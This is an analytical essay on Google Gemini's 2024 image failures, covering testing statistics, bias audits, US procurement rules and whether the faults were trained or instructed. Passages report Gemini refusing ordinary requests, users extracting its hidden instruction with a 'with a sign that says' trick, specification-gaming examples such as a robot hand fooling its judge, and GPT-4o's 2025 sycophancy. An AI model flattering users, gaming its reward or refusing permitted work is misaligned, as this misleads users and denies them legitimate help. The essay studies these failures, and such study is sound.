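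| Prompts that name a historical group | Of those, drawn wrongly | Found by 500 random prompts | Found by 5,000 random prompts | Found by two chosen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 36% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 22% | 92% | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 14% | 78% | 51% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 4% | 36% | 99% |

If historical requests are ten times rarer, random testing becomes almost useless, while the two chosen prompts work as well as before. A lower failure rate weakens both methods, and Gemini did draw the Founding Fathers correctly for some users. But even if it got only 30 per cent of historical prompts wrong, 13 chosen prompts would catch the fault 99 per cent of the time, provided that the failures were independent. The fault was rare only as a share of all requests, so finding it depended on which prompts the testers tried.

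The same numbers partly weaken the objection to Mitchell's list. Testing two prompts for each of 200 kinds of use would take 400 prompts, fewer than the 500 in the random test. A list that left out historical groups would not help, but one with only a 40 per cent chance of including them would still find the fault about 40 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the random test would.

Large-scale testing would also have found the problem. If 80,000 people, as many as had helped with Bard, had each tried one random image prompt, Gemini would have produced about 72 historical failures under the original assumptions. Google has not published how many people used the image feature before the launch. If thousands did, some of them probably saw a picture like Robertson's senators. Either they didn't report it, or they did and nobody acted on it, which would make Solana's allegation at least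 partly true.

Google's testers may also have seen a historically inaccurate picture without thinking of it as a fault. If they were scoring pictures for showing a range of people, a mixed group of senators would have earned a high mark. If a reviewer recognises a historical error only half the time, each of the two chosen prompts exposes the fault with probability 0.45 instead of 0.9, and together they catch it 70 per cent of the time instead of 99 per cent.

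A few months earlier, OpenAI had tested whether DALL·E 3's prompt rewriter added race and gender to the prompts that needed them, and which races and genders it added. For Gemini, it would have been more useful to test whether the rewriter left other prompts alone. OpenAI's description does not make clear whether its tests covered that.

OpenAI did write prompts specifically to find another rare fault, pictures of public figures. In an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, fewer than 2.6 per cent of the images contained a public figure, so the company had GPT-4 write 500 prompts that asked for them. The early version of DALL·E 3 produced public figures in 2.5 per cent of the resulting images, and the launch version produced none. OpenAI then took 500 prompts from the trial that it had already found likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7 per cent of those still did.

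That last difference is small enough to be due to chance. But the trial prompts asked for public figures less explicitly than GPT-4's did, and the early version had sometimes drawn a real celebrity when someone asked only for "a famous pop-star". Testers who write their own prompts can miss the indirect ways users ask for things, so a careful review of Gemini would have needed requests from real users as well as a list of prompts about senators and kings.

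## What Google changed, and how its image models behave now

Gemini could not draw people for six months. In late August 2024 Google began to restore the feature as it released a new image model, Imagen 3, to all users. Only paying subscribers could use it to draw people, and at first only in English. Google's announcement, *New in Gemini*, called this an early access version and credited the repair to technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red teaming and "clear product principles". One principle was that users stay in control and can ask for changes to a picture. WIRED reported that Google also added 15 trust and safety roles.

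Google's announcement did not mention race, history or prompt rewriting, so users could not tell whether the company had dropped the diversity instruction, limited it to open prompts, or given the rewriter a way to detect historical subjects. Without the instruction, Gemini would draw whoever Imagen 3 drew by default. With a rewriter that could detect historical subjects, Gemini would still vary the people in images of dog walkers.

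When Google relaunched the tool, it ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes, and all depictions of minors. The ban on minors presumably covered pictures of any family with young children, whatever its race, so it would have removed much of the unequal treatment of family pictures.

### What Google tested in Imagen 3

In its paper on Imagen 3, Google separated deliberate misuse from failures in ordinary use. The senators were a failure of the second kind, and Google used two of the tests in the paper to find such errors. A team separate from the developers looked for pictures that did not match a demographic group that the prompt either named or, like "a US senator from the 1800s", only implied through history or culture. Red teamers, both specialists and recruited participants, also tried to produce historically inaccurate pictures.

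Google published almost nothing about the results. It reported that the model "matched user expected behavior" in the mismatch tests, but didn't give the number of prompts, the failure rate or any examples. It gave no results for the historical red teaming. The paper includes figures to two decimal places for the skin tones of generic people, but doesn't report how often Imagen 3 makes historical errors, such as putting a woman in the Senate of the 1850s.

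Both tests also examined the image model alone, but Gemini's errors arose before the prompt reached it. Imagen 2 might well have passed them, since it had drawn medieval England accurately for Tom's Guide without Gemini. A test of Gemini as a whole, including any prompt rewriting it still did, would have been more useful. Google wrote that it also reviews the applications that use its models, but the paper contains no results from those reviews.

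Google did publish figures on the skew that the diversity instruction had served to correct:

| Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest skin tones (Monk 1–3), 140 professions | 71% | 59% |
| Lightest skin tones (Monk 1–3), generic prompts | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Darker skin tones (Monk 7–10), generic prompts | 8.9% | 18.3% |
| Feminine faces, 140 professions | 30% | 36% |
| Generic prompts with only one gender in the images | 50.0% | 15.5% |
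| Generic prompts with only one band of skin tone | 25.9% | 19.7% |
| Generic prompts with only one age group | 36.2% | 25.9% |

The biggest improvement was in prompts that always produced the same gender. How good Imagen 3's 15.5 per cent is depends on how many images Google generated for each prompt, which the paper does not give. Imagen 3 drew men in 62.5 per cent of these pictures overall. If it did so at the same rate for every prompt, and Google generated four images each time, all four would show the same gender by chance in

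0.625⁴ + 0.375⁴ = 0.17,

or 17 per cent of cases. Imagen 3 would then have almost no prompts with a fixed gender. With eight images, the chance figure drops to about 2 per cent, and 15.5 per cent would mean that a good many prompts still had one.

Skin tone changed less. Darker faces became about twice as common, but roughly three in five faces were still in the lightest band. Some of the improvement probably came from the training data. Google had several Gemini models write new captions for the training pictures to cover a wider range of concepts, and it reviewed how the data represented people. A less skewed image model needs less correction from hidden instructions. But a model that draws more women in general may also draw more of them in the nineteenth-century Senate, so reducing the skew does not by itself make historical images accurate.

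These figures describe a model that Google has since retired. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* says that a separate team evaluated the next version for representation, among other subjects. According to *Google Imagen 4*, a guide by invideo, which sells access to such models, Google then withdrew all Imagen 3 and 4 models from its cloud platform during 2026 and directed developers to the Nano Banana models, which are part of the Gemini family. Google DeepMind's notes on one of the newer models, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, still list factuality and world knowledge among its limitations.

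### Who a later Google model draws by default

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested one of these successors, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the original Nano Banana), alongside OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The four prompts were "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Balestri generated 400 images per prompt from each model, 3,200 in all, using the versions available on 28 January 2026. Face-analysis software then estimated the race, gender and age of each person.

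| | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 1.4% | 0% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.4% |
| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Average age | 26.5 | 31.7 |

Balestri's summary puts the white share at more than 96 per cent for both models. That is correct for the two combined (96.4 per cent), though Gemini's own share was slightly lower. The software classed none of the 1,600 people in Gemini's images as Black or Asian. If the images were independent, the true rate for each group is very probably below 0.2 per cent.

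The models had opposite gender skews, and GPT Image's skew depended heavily on the prompt's wording. It drew men in 99.2 per cent of images for "a human being" but women in 72.5 per cent of images for "someone". Gemini drew mostly women for all four prompts, from 86.5 per cent for "a human being" to 99.5 per cent for "someone".

The skin-tone measurements complicate the result for race. Gemini's faces averaged between 4.2 and 5.1 on the ten-point Monk scale, depending on the prompt, and GPT Image's between 3.4 and 3.9. For "a person", Gemini's average was 5.14 with a standard deviation of 0.61. With a spread that narrow, at most about 8 per cent of those faces could have been in the lightest band. Google had placed 69 per cent of Imagen 2's faces in that band, but it measured skin tone differently, so the comparison is rough. Balestri observed that Gemini and GPT Image often gave women blush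 and warm make-up, which makes skin measure darker.

Even so, many of the people the software labelled white had medium skin tones, which are probably the hardest to assign to a racial group. Balestri treats the labels as approximations. Even if the software mislabelled race as often as FairFace did, white people would still be a large majority in Gemini's pictures, but the pictures may have included some Black or Asian people even though the software counted none.

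### Whether Google has swung back

Balestri's audit found that the default person is almost always white, but this is weak evidence that Google overreacted to the 2024 failure, in which senators were never white. This is mainly because Balestri used the developer interface, while the 2024 pictures came from the Gemini app, which added its own text to the prompt. Imagen 2 had its own skew, so a developer who used it directly in February 2024 might have seen the same sort of default as Balestri did, even while app users were getting diverse senators.

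The gender results also don't fit the idea of a return to the old default. Imagen 2 drew men in about two-thirds of Google's generic test pictures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women in 94 per cent of Balestri's. Balestri suggests that tuning against the male bias in the training data may have over-corrected for it. This is a guess, because the study looked only at outputs, not at how Google built the model. It also requires the tuning to have changed gender but not race, since a general push for diversity would be unlikely to produce 1,600 people with no Black or Asian faces.

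OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 also defaulted to white people, and *BAFIS* (2026), a study of prompts about occupations in English and German, found a significant preference for white faces in every model it tested. The preference was stronger for German prompts. These findings make it less likely that Gemini's default came from a decision Google made after the scandal.

Someone could test the idea fairly easily by running the same neutral prompts through the app and the developer interface on the same day. If the app's pictures were much more varied, Google would still be correcting the skew in the app, perhaps by rewriting prompts. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, or an audit like Balestri's of the Google image models released since.

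Reporters have since documented a different failure. In November 2025, *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* (Ricker, 2025) described how easily The Verge got the Gemini app to draw a second shooter at Dealey Plaza, where President Kennedy was killed, and Mickey Mouse flying a plane into the Twin Towers. The article reported few filters or guardrails. Gemini drew these false scenes as requested, whereas in 2024 it had produced false scenes for people who asked for history. Google had said that it developed Imagen 3 to follow the user's request as closely as possible, and a later model with the same aim would draw a false scene on request unless a filter stopped it.

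Nano Banana 2 still returned no picture for many of IMPLICIT-Bench's deliberately difficult prompts about race, so Google has not loosened all of its restrictions.

### How the pictures shaped US purchasing rules

By 2025, American politicians had made the Gemini pictures a symbol of "woke AI". At a summit in Paris that February, with Pichai sitting nearby, Vice President JD Vance complained that Google's image generator had tried to tell people George Washington was Black. Vance promised that the Trump administration would keep American AI free from ideological bias, according to The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention*. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Google and 14 other technology companies about their past efforts to "advance equity" in AI. *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*,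 an essay published by the Australian Academy of the Humanities, argued instead that technical errors had produced flawed pictures that seemed to confirm existing fears of white replacement.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), in July 2025. It cites the historical pictures and a model that would not celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for other races, which matches what Fox Business had reported about Gemini. The order allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritise historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily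 see them.

The order only loosely fits the case that inspired it. It covers models that generate "natural-language responses", so it would apply to Gemini's chat model and rewriter but not to Imagen 2. Its exception for judgements visible to users is more relevant, because Google might have satisfied the neutrality principle by showing users its hidden diversity instruction. The images of senators would still have been historically inaccurate.

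In December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, sent agencies their guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum told them to ask every vendor of a language model for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, details of filters, and the results of red teaming and bias tests. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. For image generators, they need to use the guidance only "where practicable". The memorandum expires after two years unless the office extends it.

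The basic documents would probably not have exposed Gemini's fault, because a short model card could have left out the diversity measure, as Google's launch announcement did. The optional request for system prompts would have been more useful. If Google had trained its guidance into a separate rewriter, as Solana's sources said, an agency would also have needed to ask about that training, which the memorandum allows. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

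The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, had more trouble turning the principles into contract terms. Its March 2026 draft named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of a forbidden dogma. The law firm Baker Botts warned that the government might treat companies' tests for demographic bias in their models, which state laws increasingly require, as ideological content. The agency revised the draft, but Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had major objections in August, some to the principles and others to the treatment of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

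GSA's final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions and prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias or makes a model less truthful or less capable. If an agency had been using Gemini under such a clause in February 2024, Google might have had to explain what had made Gemini more cautious "over time".

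The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A day later the Pentagon issued its own guidance, which still names the principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memo makes compliance with the White House's directives mandatory and supplies contract templates that each part of the department can adapt. A company that sells the same model to the GSA and the Pentagon could therefore face different wording in each contract.

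Critics of the earlier drafts were mostly relieved by GSA's retreat. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, expected the shorter clause to do much less harm but thought officials could still use it to pressure vendors politically. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

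Supporters of the order have a reasonable case when the facts are clear. A government that uses AI to prepare teaching material or summarise records has good reason to reject a system that changes historical facts because of hidden instructions. The rules are much harder to apply when the facts don't determine the answer.

### Disagreement over open prompts

History can tell a developer who served in the Senate in 1850, but it can't settle who should appear when someone asks for "a person". A developer could give each group an equal share, match the population of the user's country, or leave the model's default alone. The choice makes a large difference to what one user sees. The table assumes sets of four images drawn independently, with an invented country that is 60 per cent white:

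| Share of white people in the pictures | Sets with only white people | Sets with no white people |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (equal shares for five groups) | 0.2% | 41% |
| 60% (matched to the country) | 13% | 3% |
| 95.9% (Gemini's rate in Balestri's audit) | 85% | almost none |

Users who think the pictures should match the country's population would find the equal draw badly wrong, and so might users who keep getting sets with no white people. Users who want every group to appear equally often would see matching the population as a failure, because it makes small minorities rare. Matching also requires choosing a country, and a global company has users in many.

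The order makes the conflict worse because its description of "DEI" includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Correcting the skew that Balestri measured would mean changing racial representation on purpose, while a developer who left it alone would be selling a model that reproduces what Balestri calls a narrow and exclusionary norm. The default isn't neutral, because it depends on which pictures the company collected, which it filtered out and how it captioned the rest.

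Showing users the rewritten prompt would avoid part of this dispute. It would fit the order's exception for judgements that users can readily see, and it would help people who want more variety than the default provides. Companies would still have to choose a default, but users who got inaccurate images of senators could find the added words and delete them.

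## Whether the behaviour was trained, instructed or intended

Deleting the added words is also the simplest way to find the source of such a fault. If the fault stops when engineers remove one part of a system, the system needed that part to produce it. Google could have run such tests within a day, and may well have, but it has published no results. Outsiders have had to rely on leaks, screenshots and a few accidental experiments.

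People disagreed partly about engineering and partly about motive. Some thought Google had trained a bias into the model, others blamed a badly written instruction, and others thought the policy had worked exactly as Google wanted.

### Where the extra diversity came from

The image model, Imagen 2, is an unlikely source of the extra variety, because it mostly drew light-skinned people and drew medieval England accurately when Tom's Guide used it without Gemini. The variety almost certainly came from the text that Gemini sent to it. Users reportedly exposed some of that text by ending a request for a historically accurate medieval English king with the words "with a sign that says", which produced a picture with a sign reading "black african".

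The rule that added those words could have been in a hidden instruction, in the weights of a fine-tuned rewriter, or in both. Two tests would help distinguish these possibilities. The first deletes the instruction and changes nothing else. The second keeps the instruction but replaces the rewriter with the version from before Google's fine-tuning. The table shows whether the diverse senators should still appear in each case.

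| Where the rule was | Instruction deleted | Rewriter replaced | Both changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuned rewriter only | Yes | No | No |
| Both, and either was enough | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both, and each needed the other | No | No | No |
| Image model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If either the instruction or the rewriter was enough to cause the behaviour, it would continue when engineers removed only one of them, and the removed part would seem not to be a cause. Engineers would have to remove both at once to find the cause.

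Google may have trained the rule into a separate rewriter. Solana's sources described a rewriter that Google had fine-tuned on examples of its diversity guidance. But in the Fairchild exchange that Know Your Meme reproduced, Gemini's text reply referred to a request for diversity that the user had not made. If the rule had existed only in the rewriter's weights, the chat model would not have seen any such request. The chat model had therefore probably received an instruction, even if the rewriter had also learned the rule.

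The choice of replacement matters because a more capable language model might follow the same instruction while making fewer historical errors, as most of the models in Peinl's experiment did. The fault would then shrink even though the instruction had caused it. If Google used LoRA, as Solana reported, its engineers could avoid this problem by switching off the added matrices, which would restore the earlier model exactly.

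They would also have needed very few pictures. Under the equal draw of ethnicities and genders in the earlier senator calculation, about 66 per cent of four-picture sets contain no white man. If the rule were still active after a deletion, the chance that five sets in a row would each include one is

0.344⁵ = 0.005,

or about 1 in 200. Five such sets would be good evidence that the deletion had worked.

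"Trained" and "instructed" overlap here. In Solana's account, the rule started as written guidance and was then trained into the rewriter's weights, after which deleting the guidance would have had no effect. Instructions also work only because developers train models to follow them. Deleting Gemini's diversity instruction would have left its general tendency to follow instructions in place, so another badly written instruction could have caused a similar problem.

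### Where the refusals came from

It is harder to tell whether the refusals came from the model or from the product built around it. Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google's "underlying AI models", which suggests a fault in the product. He then wrote that "the model" had become too cautious, which suggests a change in the weights, though he may not have meant either phrase so precisely.

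The day before his explanation, Platformer attributed the refusals to prompt rewriting. It seems to have treated two different outcomes as one, because it said Gemini refused to draw white men when the app had often drawn other people instead. A rewriter could cause that substitution, but it would not normally produce a written refusal to draw a white couple.

Google could have separated the possible causes with three changes, made one at a time:

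- Turn off the filters. If Gemini then draws the couple, a filter had blocked the request.
- Delete the chat model's hidden instructions. If the refusals stop, something in those instructions had caused them.
- Restore an earlier version of the chat model. If the refusals stop while the filters and instructions stay the same, the newer version's training had caused them.

Google's logs might have made the tests unnecessary, by showing which component stopped each request. Outsiders had only Gemini's inconsistent explanations.

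The text answers are better evidence of training, because Gemini showed similar caution across subjects that no single instruction was likely to cover. The New York Times opinion piece *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024) described the answers as "a weird emanation of the A.I.'s underlying worldview". It cited a test in which Gemini argued for being child-free but not for having a large family. In another, Gemini refused on ethical grounds to give a recipe for foie gras but treated cannibalism as morally complex.

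The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected more of these in *The Gemini Incident Continues*. Gemini would argue that the country singer Hank Williams Sr. was a better musician than his son Hank Jr., but not the reverse. It gave advice on running an Ethereum staking operation but not a Bitcoin mining one. Google probably didn't write a policy about the Williams family, so this looks more like an accident of training or chance. Chance is a serious possibility because Gemini's answers varied between attempts. For example, it refused to write one user a birthday toast for Jeff Bezos, but wrote one when Mowshowitz asked.

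Mowshowitz also found that Google had fixed some of the worst answers within days. That speed suggests Google edited instructions or filters rather than retraining the model. But a new instruction can hide a trained tendency without removing it, so the quick fix is weak evidence of where the fault came from.

The Dispatch treated Gemini's text and pictures as separate problems. It argued that the reviewers who ranked Gemini's answers during training had given it a general progressive leaning, which made it more likely to evade or mishandle questions about the right. It called it "deeply unlikely" that anyone at Google had told Gemini to equate Hitler with Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist. This is plausible, but The Dispatch inferred the reviewers' influence from the politics of Google's staff and had no training data to check it.

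The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14319* (2025) blamed the historical pictures on a model "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy" but gave no cause for the refusals. However, the public evidence that training was the cause is stronger for the refusals than for the pictures.

### What Google intended

Finding the faulty part would not show what Google intended it to do. A company can intend an aim, such as showing a range of people, a rule, such as adding ethnicities to every request for people, or a particular output, such as a Native American woman in the Senate of the 1850s. Much of the argument about Gemini comes from treating evidence that Google intended one of these as evidence that it intended another.

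The dispute over Google's aim is mostly about whether the company was sincere. Raghavan wrote that Google wanted the feature to work well for users all over the world. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought Google was willing to create "entirely new realities" because it feared bad press, and called this "abject timidity" at best. According to UnHerd (2024), the investor Marc Andreessen saw political control as the motive and said AI companies had built "censorship machines" from the start. These motives could coexist in a large company, and any of them could have led to the same prompt rewriter, so nobody can tell from the pictures which was the main one.

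There is much less doubt about the rule, because someone wrote the instruction that users extracted, and it called for different genders and ethnicities in "each depiction including people". The Dispatch was right that this could be "deliberate engineering and not a mistake", particularly since the text also barred the model from revealing the guidelines. A former researcher at Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories, similarly told Block and Reingold that the model in general was "just a series of decisions that humans have made". But people often write "each" without considering every case it covers. The wording shows that Google wanted varied people in its pictures, but it doesn't show that the author had thought about requests for nineteenth-century senators.

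The main disagreement is over whether Google intended the output. Andreessen called it "100% intentional" in December 2024 and said that large groups of people at AI companies write such policies down and encode them in their systems. Ed Morrissey argued in Hot Air's *Former Google Insiders* that Gemini had not malfunctioned and had done what Google wanted. Both relied on their beliefs about the politics of technology companies, and Morrissey also drew on the former employees in Block and Reingold's article. That kind of evidence can help explain why Google adopted the rule and why few people inside the company objected, but it can't show that anyone wanted the images of senators.

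The outputs also fit poorly with a single policy that worked as designed. The extracted instruction required equal representation of all groups, so a system that obeyed it would have drawn white couples along with the others, but Gemini refused to. If Google had meant to exclude white people altogether, Robertson would not have got Founding Fathers who were nearly all white, and her colleague's set of German soldiers would not have included a white man. Nobody has produced evidence of a second policy for the refusals, though someone could still argue that Google had one.

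Mowshowitz made a better argument for intent. If a system adds a diversity request to every image prompt, whatever the context, the results are easy to predict. He considered this strong evidence of a deliberate choice and called Google's explanation disingenuous. He still thought the truth was probably a mixture, in which staff had not fully realised what the system would draw and had not realised how bad it would look.

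Staff may have failed to predict that the system would produce the senators, or they may have expected them and wrongly thought the public would not mind. The pictures would be a side effect either way, but Google would be more to blame in the second case, where staff accepted the output without aiming for it.

Several of Solana's sources said the Gemini team came to see the pictures of Black and Asian Nazis as the mistake, because they offended people of colour, but did not see the absence of white people from other pictures as a mistake. His account is hostile and describes what the team believed afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what anyone intended in January. He also reported that nobody he spoke to could name a person responsible. One group may have set the aim and another written the rule, without anyone approving the pictures that resulted.

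Google's explanation of the output is the most plausible, but Raghavan weakened it slightly by adding a paragraph about hallucinations, cases where a language model "just gets things wrong". The senators were not hallucinations, because the rewritten prompts very probably specified them.

### Whether it was specification gaming

Alberto Romero offered a more technical explanation in his Algorithmic Bridge article *Google Gemini Anti-Whiteness Disaster Is a Cautionary Tale About... Gaming?* He assumed that Google had fine-tuned Gemini with human feedback and had probably added a hidden instruction as well. He accepted that Google chose to prioritise diversity but did not think it expected Indian Vikings or Black British kings, a result he called specification gaming.

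*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, designers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block upside down instead. If the blocks are the same size, this raises the bottom face as high as stacking would, with much less effort. In another, a boat in a racing game was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly, without finishing the race.

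In both examples, a system learned by trial and error to raise its score and found a way its designers had not considered. Nothing known about the senators involves such a search. The instruction called for different genders and ethnicities, and the rewriter supplied them, which is better described as obedience than as gaming. Romero himself wrote that Google had not considered that Gemini would "obediently apply those same instructions" to medieval kings.

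Romero's reading has some support in the definition. Krakovna and colleagues begin with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food. His wish was granted literally, without anyone searching for a loophole. They also use "task specification" broadly, to cover many aspects of how developers build a system. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming* distinguishes failures to capture the task in the objective from mistaken assumptions about the environment and from tampering with the objective. Gemini's instruction would be a failure to capture the task, because even a perfect rewriter that followed it to the letter would have put women in the Senate of the 1850s.

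But if the term covers every instruction that a system follows too literally, it no longer distinguishes between faults that need different fixes. An engineer can correct a badly written instruction, and a system that follows instructions will behave differently on the next request. A system that has learned to exploit a flawed reward will usually keep doing so until someone retrains it.

Better models also affect the two faults differently. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate, unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so gaming can get worse as systems improve. Prompt rewriting seems to improve with better models, since the larger models in Peinl's tests handled it better than the small Phi-4.

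Even if Google fine-tuned the rewriter, Romero would not necessarily be right. A model trained on examples, as in Solana's account, learns to imitate them and has no score to exploit. Romero's label would fit if Google had instead rewarded the rewriter for the variety of people in its pictures, because adding women to pictures of the Senate would have been an easy way to increase the reward. No public evidence suggests that Google did this.

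The refusals are a better candidate for specification gaming. A chat model that learned to refuse anything risky-looking, because its developer rewarded safety far more than helpfulness, would satisfy the safety objective as written but defeat its purpose. Models can also game human feedback. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the person judging it think it had grasped the object. Google has not published how it scored refusals in training, so specification gaming remains a guess in Gemini's case.

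### Evidence about trained dispositions

In February 2024, the Gemini app tended to diversify historical groups, at least for some wordings. This was a tendency of the whole system, whether the rule was trained into a model or written in an instruction. It is much harder to infer anything about training from the pictures. If a hidden instruction produced them, they show that a language model followed a general rule even where its knowledge of history should have made it stop. In that case, deleting a few sentences would have removed the tendency.

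If Google had trained the rule into a rewriter, the pictures could be more informative, depending on the training examples. Applying the rule to historical subjects would be an unforeseen effect of training if the examples included only people like mechanics and dog walkers, but if they included diverse senators from the past, the rewriter would only have copied them. Settling this would require the examples, or at least a count of how many were historical.

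The refusals are more promising evidence of a trained disposition than the widely shared pictures of senators and soldiers, which people most often cite as proof of what Google trained its AI to do. No known instruction told Gemini to refuse, Google said it did not want the refusals, and similar caution appeared in text about unrelated subjects, such as a refusal to write a foie gras recipe. However, the refusals are also the least publicly documented part of the case.

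## What the episode shows about predicting how a tuned model will behave

The Gemini affair supports an argument about how well developers can foresee the effects of their own changes. The argument has four steps:

1. Google tuned Gemini for an aim it could state, which was to show a range of people and avoid known kinds of harm.
2. The tuning also changed how Gemini handled requests outside that aim, such as a nineteenth-century senator or a white couple.
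3. Google reviewed the product before the launch, and the review did not stop the release.
4. So knowing what a developer changed, and why, is not enough to predict how the tuned model will behave.

Google's aim is well documented. Raghavan stated it, and his account matches both the instruction that users extracted and what employees told Solana. The pictures show just as clearly that the model's behaviour also changed outside that aim. The evidence linking the refusals to tuning is mostly Raghavan's statement that the model had become more cautious than Google intended.

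Google's review failed, but that doesn't necessarily mean the fault was hard to find. The reviewers may not have looked for it, or may have tested a version without the prompt rewriter. Some staff may also have given a warning that nobody acted on.

The conclusion also depends on equating knowing the purpose of a change with knowing the change itself. As Mowshowitz pointed out, someone who had read the instruction to vary gender and ethnicity in every picture of people could have deduced that Gemini would depict a Native American woman in the Senate of the 1850s. Knowing only that Google wanted its pictures to suit users all over the world would not have been enough. For the pictures, then, the argument shows only that results are hard to predict from a purpose alone.

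If Gemini's refusals came from training, they might support the stronger claim that an engineer could read every training example and still not know whether the model would learn to avoid hateful requests or to avoid the word "white". But nobody outside Google can say whether the refusals, or the pictures, came from training. That claim needs evidence from cases where a developer is known to have changed the model's weights.

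### Notoriety and haste

Gemini is a single case, and people discuss it because it went so badly. Companies tune their models constantly, and updates that work as intended rarely make the news, so Gemini shouldn't be used to estimate how often tuning goes wrong. But one counterexample is enough to show that knowing the purpose of tuning isn't enough to predict how a model will behave. Similar pictures from Meta's and Adobe's tools make it less likely that Gemini was a freak accident, although reporters tested Meta's tool again because of what had happened at Google.

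Another objection is that the failure happened because Google was in a hurry, and so it shows nothing about AI models in general. Brin blamed poor testing, and a couple of well-chosen prompts would probably have revealed the problem with the images of senators.

Google did not find the fault before the launch because it was in a hurry. But even a hurried team would have known the effects of the change if its purpose had been enough to predict them. Time mattered only because someone had to run tests. Google's haste is a stronger objection to the claim that even a careful company cannot predict side effects. Gemini is weak evidence for that claim, and an update that OpenAI released a year later tests it more fairly.

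### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the company wanted to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective. Instead, ChatGPT became sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them. It praised almost any idea users put to it, and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

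In GPT-4o's case, training certainly changed the weights. OpenAI updates the model by fine-tuning it on good responses and then using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

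In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its developer forum, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Some invented numbers show how two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores:

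| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (before) | 0.685 | 0.560 |
| 30% (either change alone) | 0.670 | 0.620 |
| 45% (both changes) | 0.655 | 0.680 |

Training shifts from favouring honesty to favouring flattery only when both changes are made, so a team that tested them one at a time would have approved each of them.

OpenAI ran its usual checks before releasing the update. Its automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', the people who tried the update seemed to like it. But an A/B test is a poor way to detect flattery, because people often enjoy being flattered, so the fault may have raised the score OpenAI was relying on. A Google tester who scored pictures for variety would have had the same problem, because a mixed group of senators would have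 scored well.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its own guidelines for the model discouraged it, but none of the tests required before release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numerical results than to the testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

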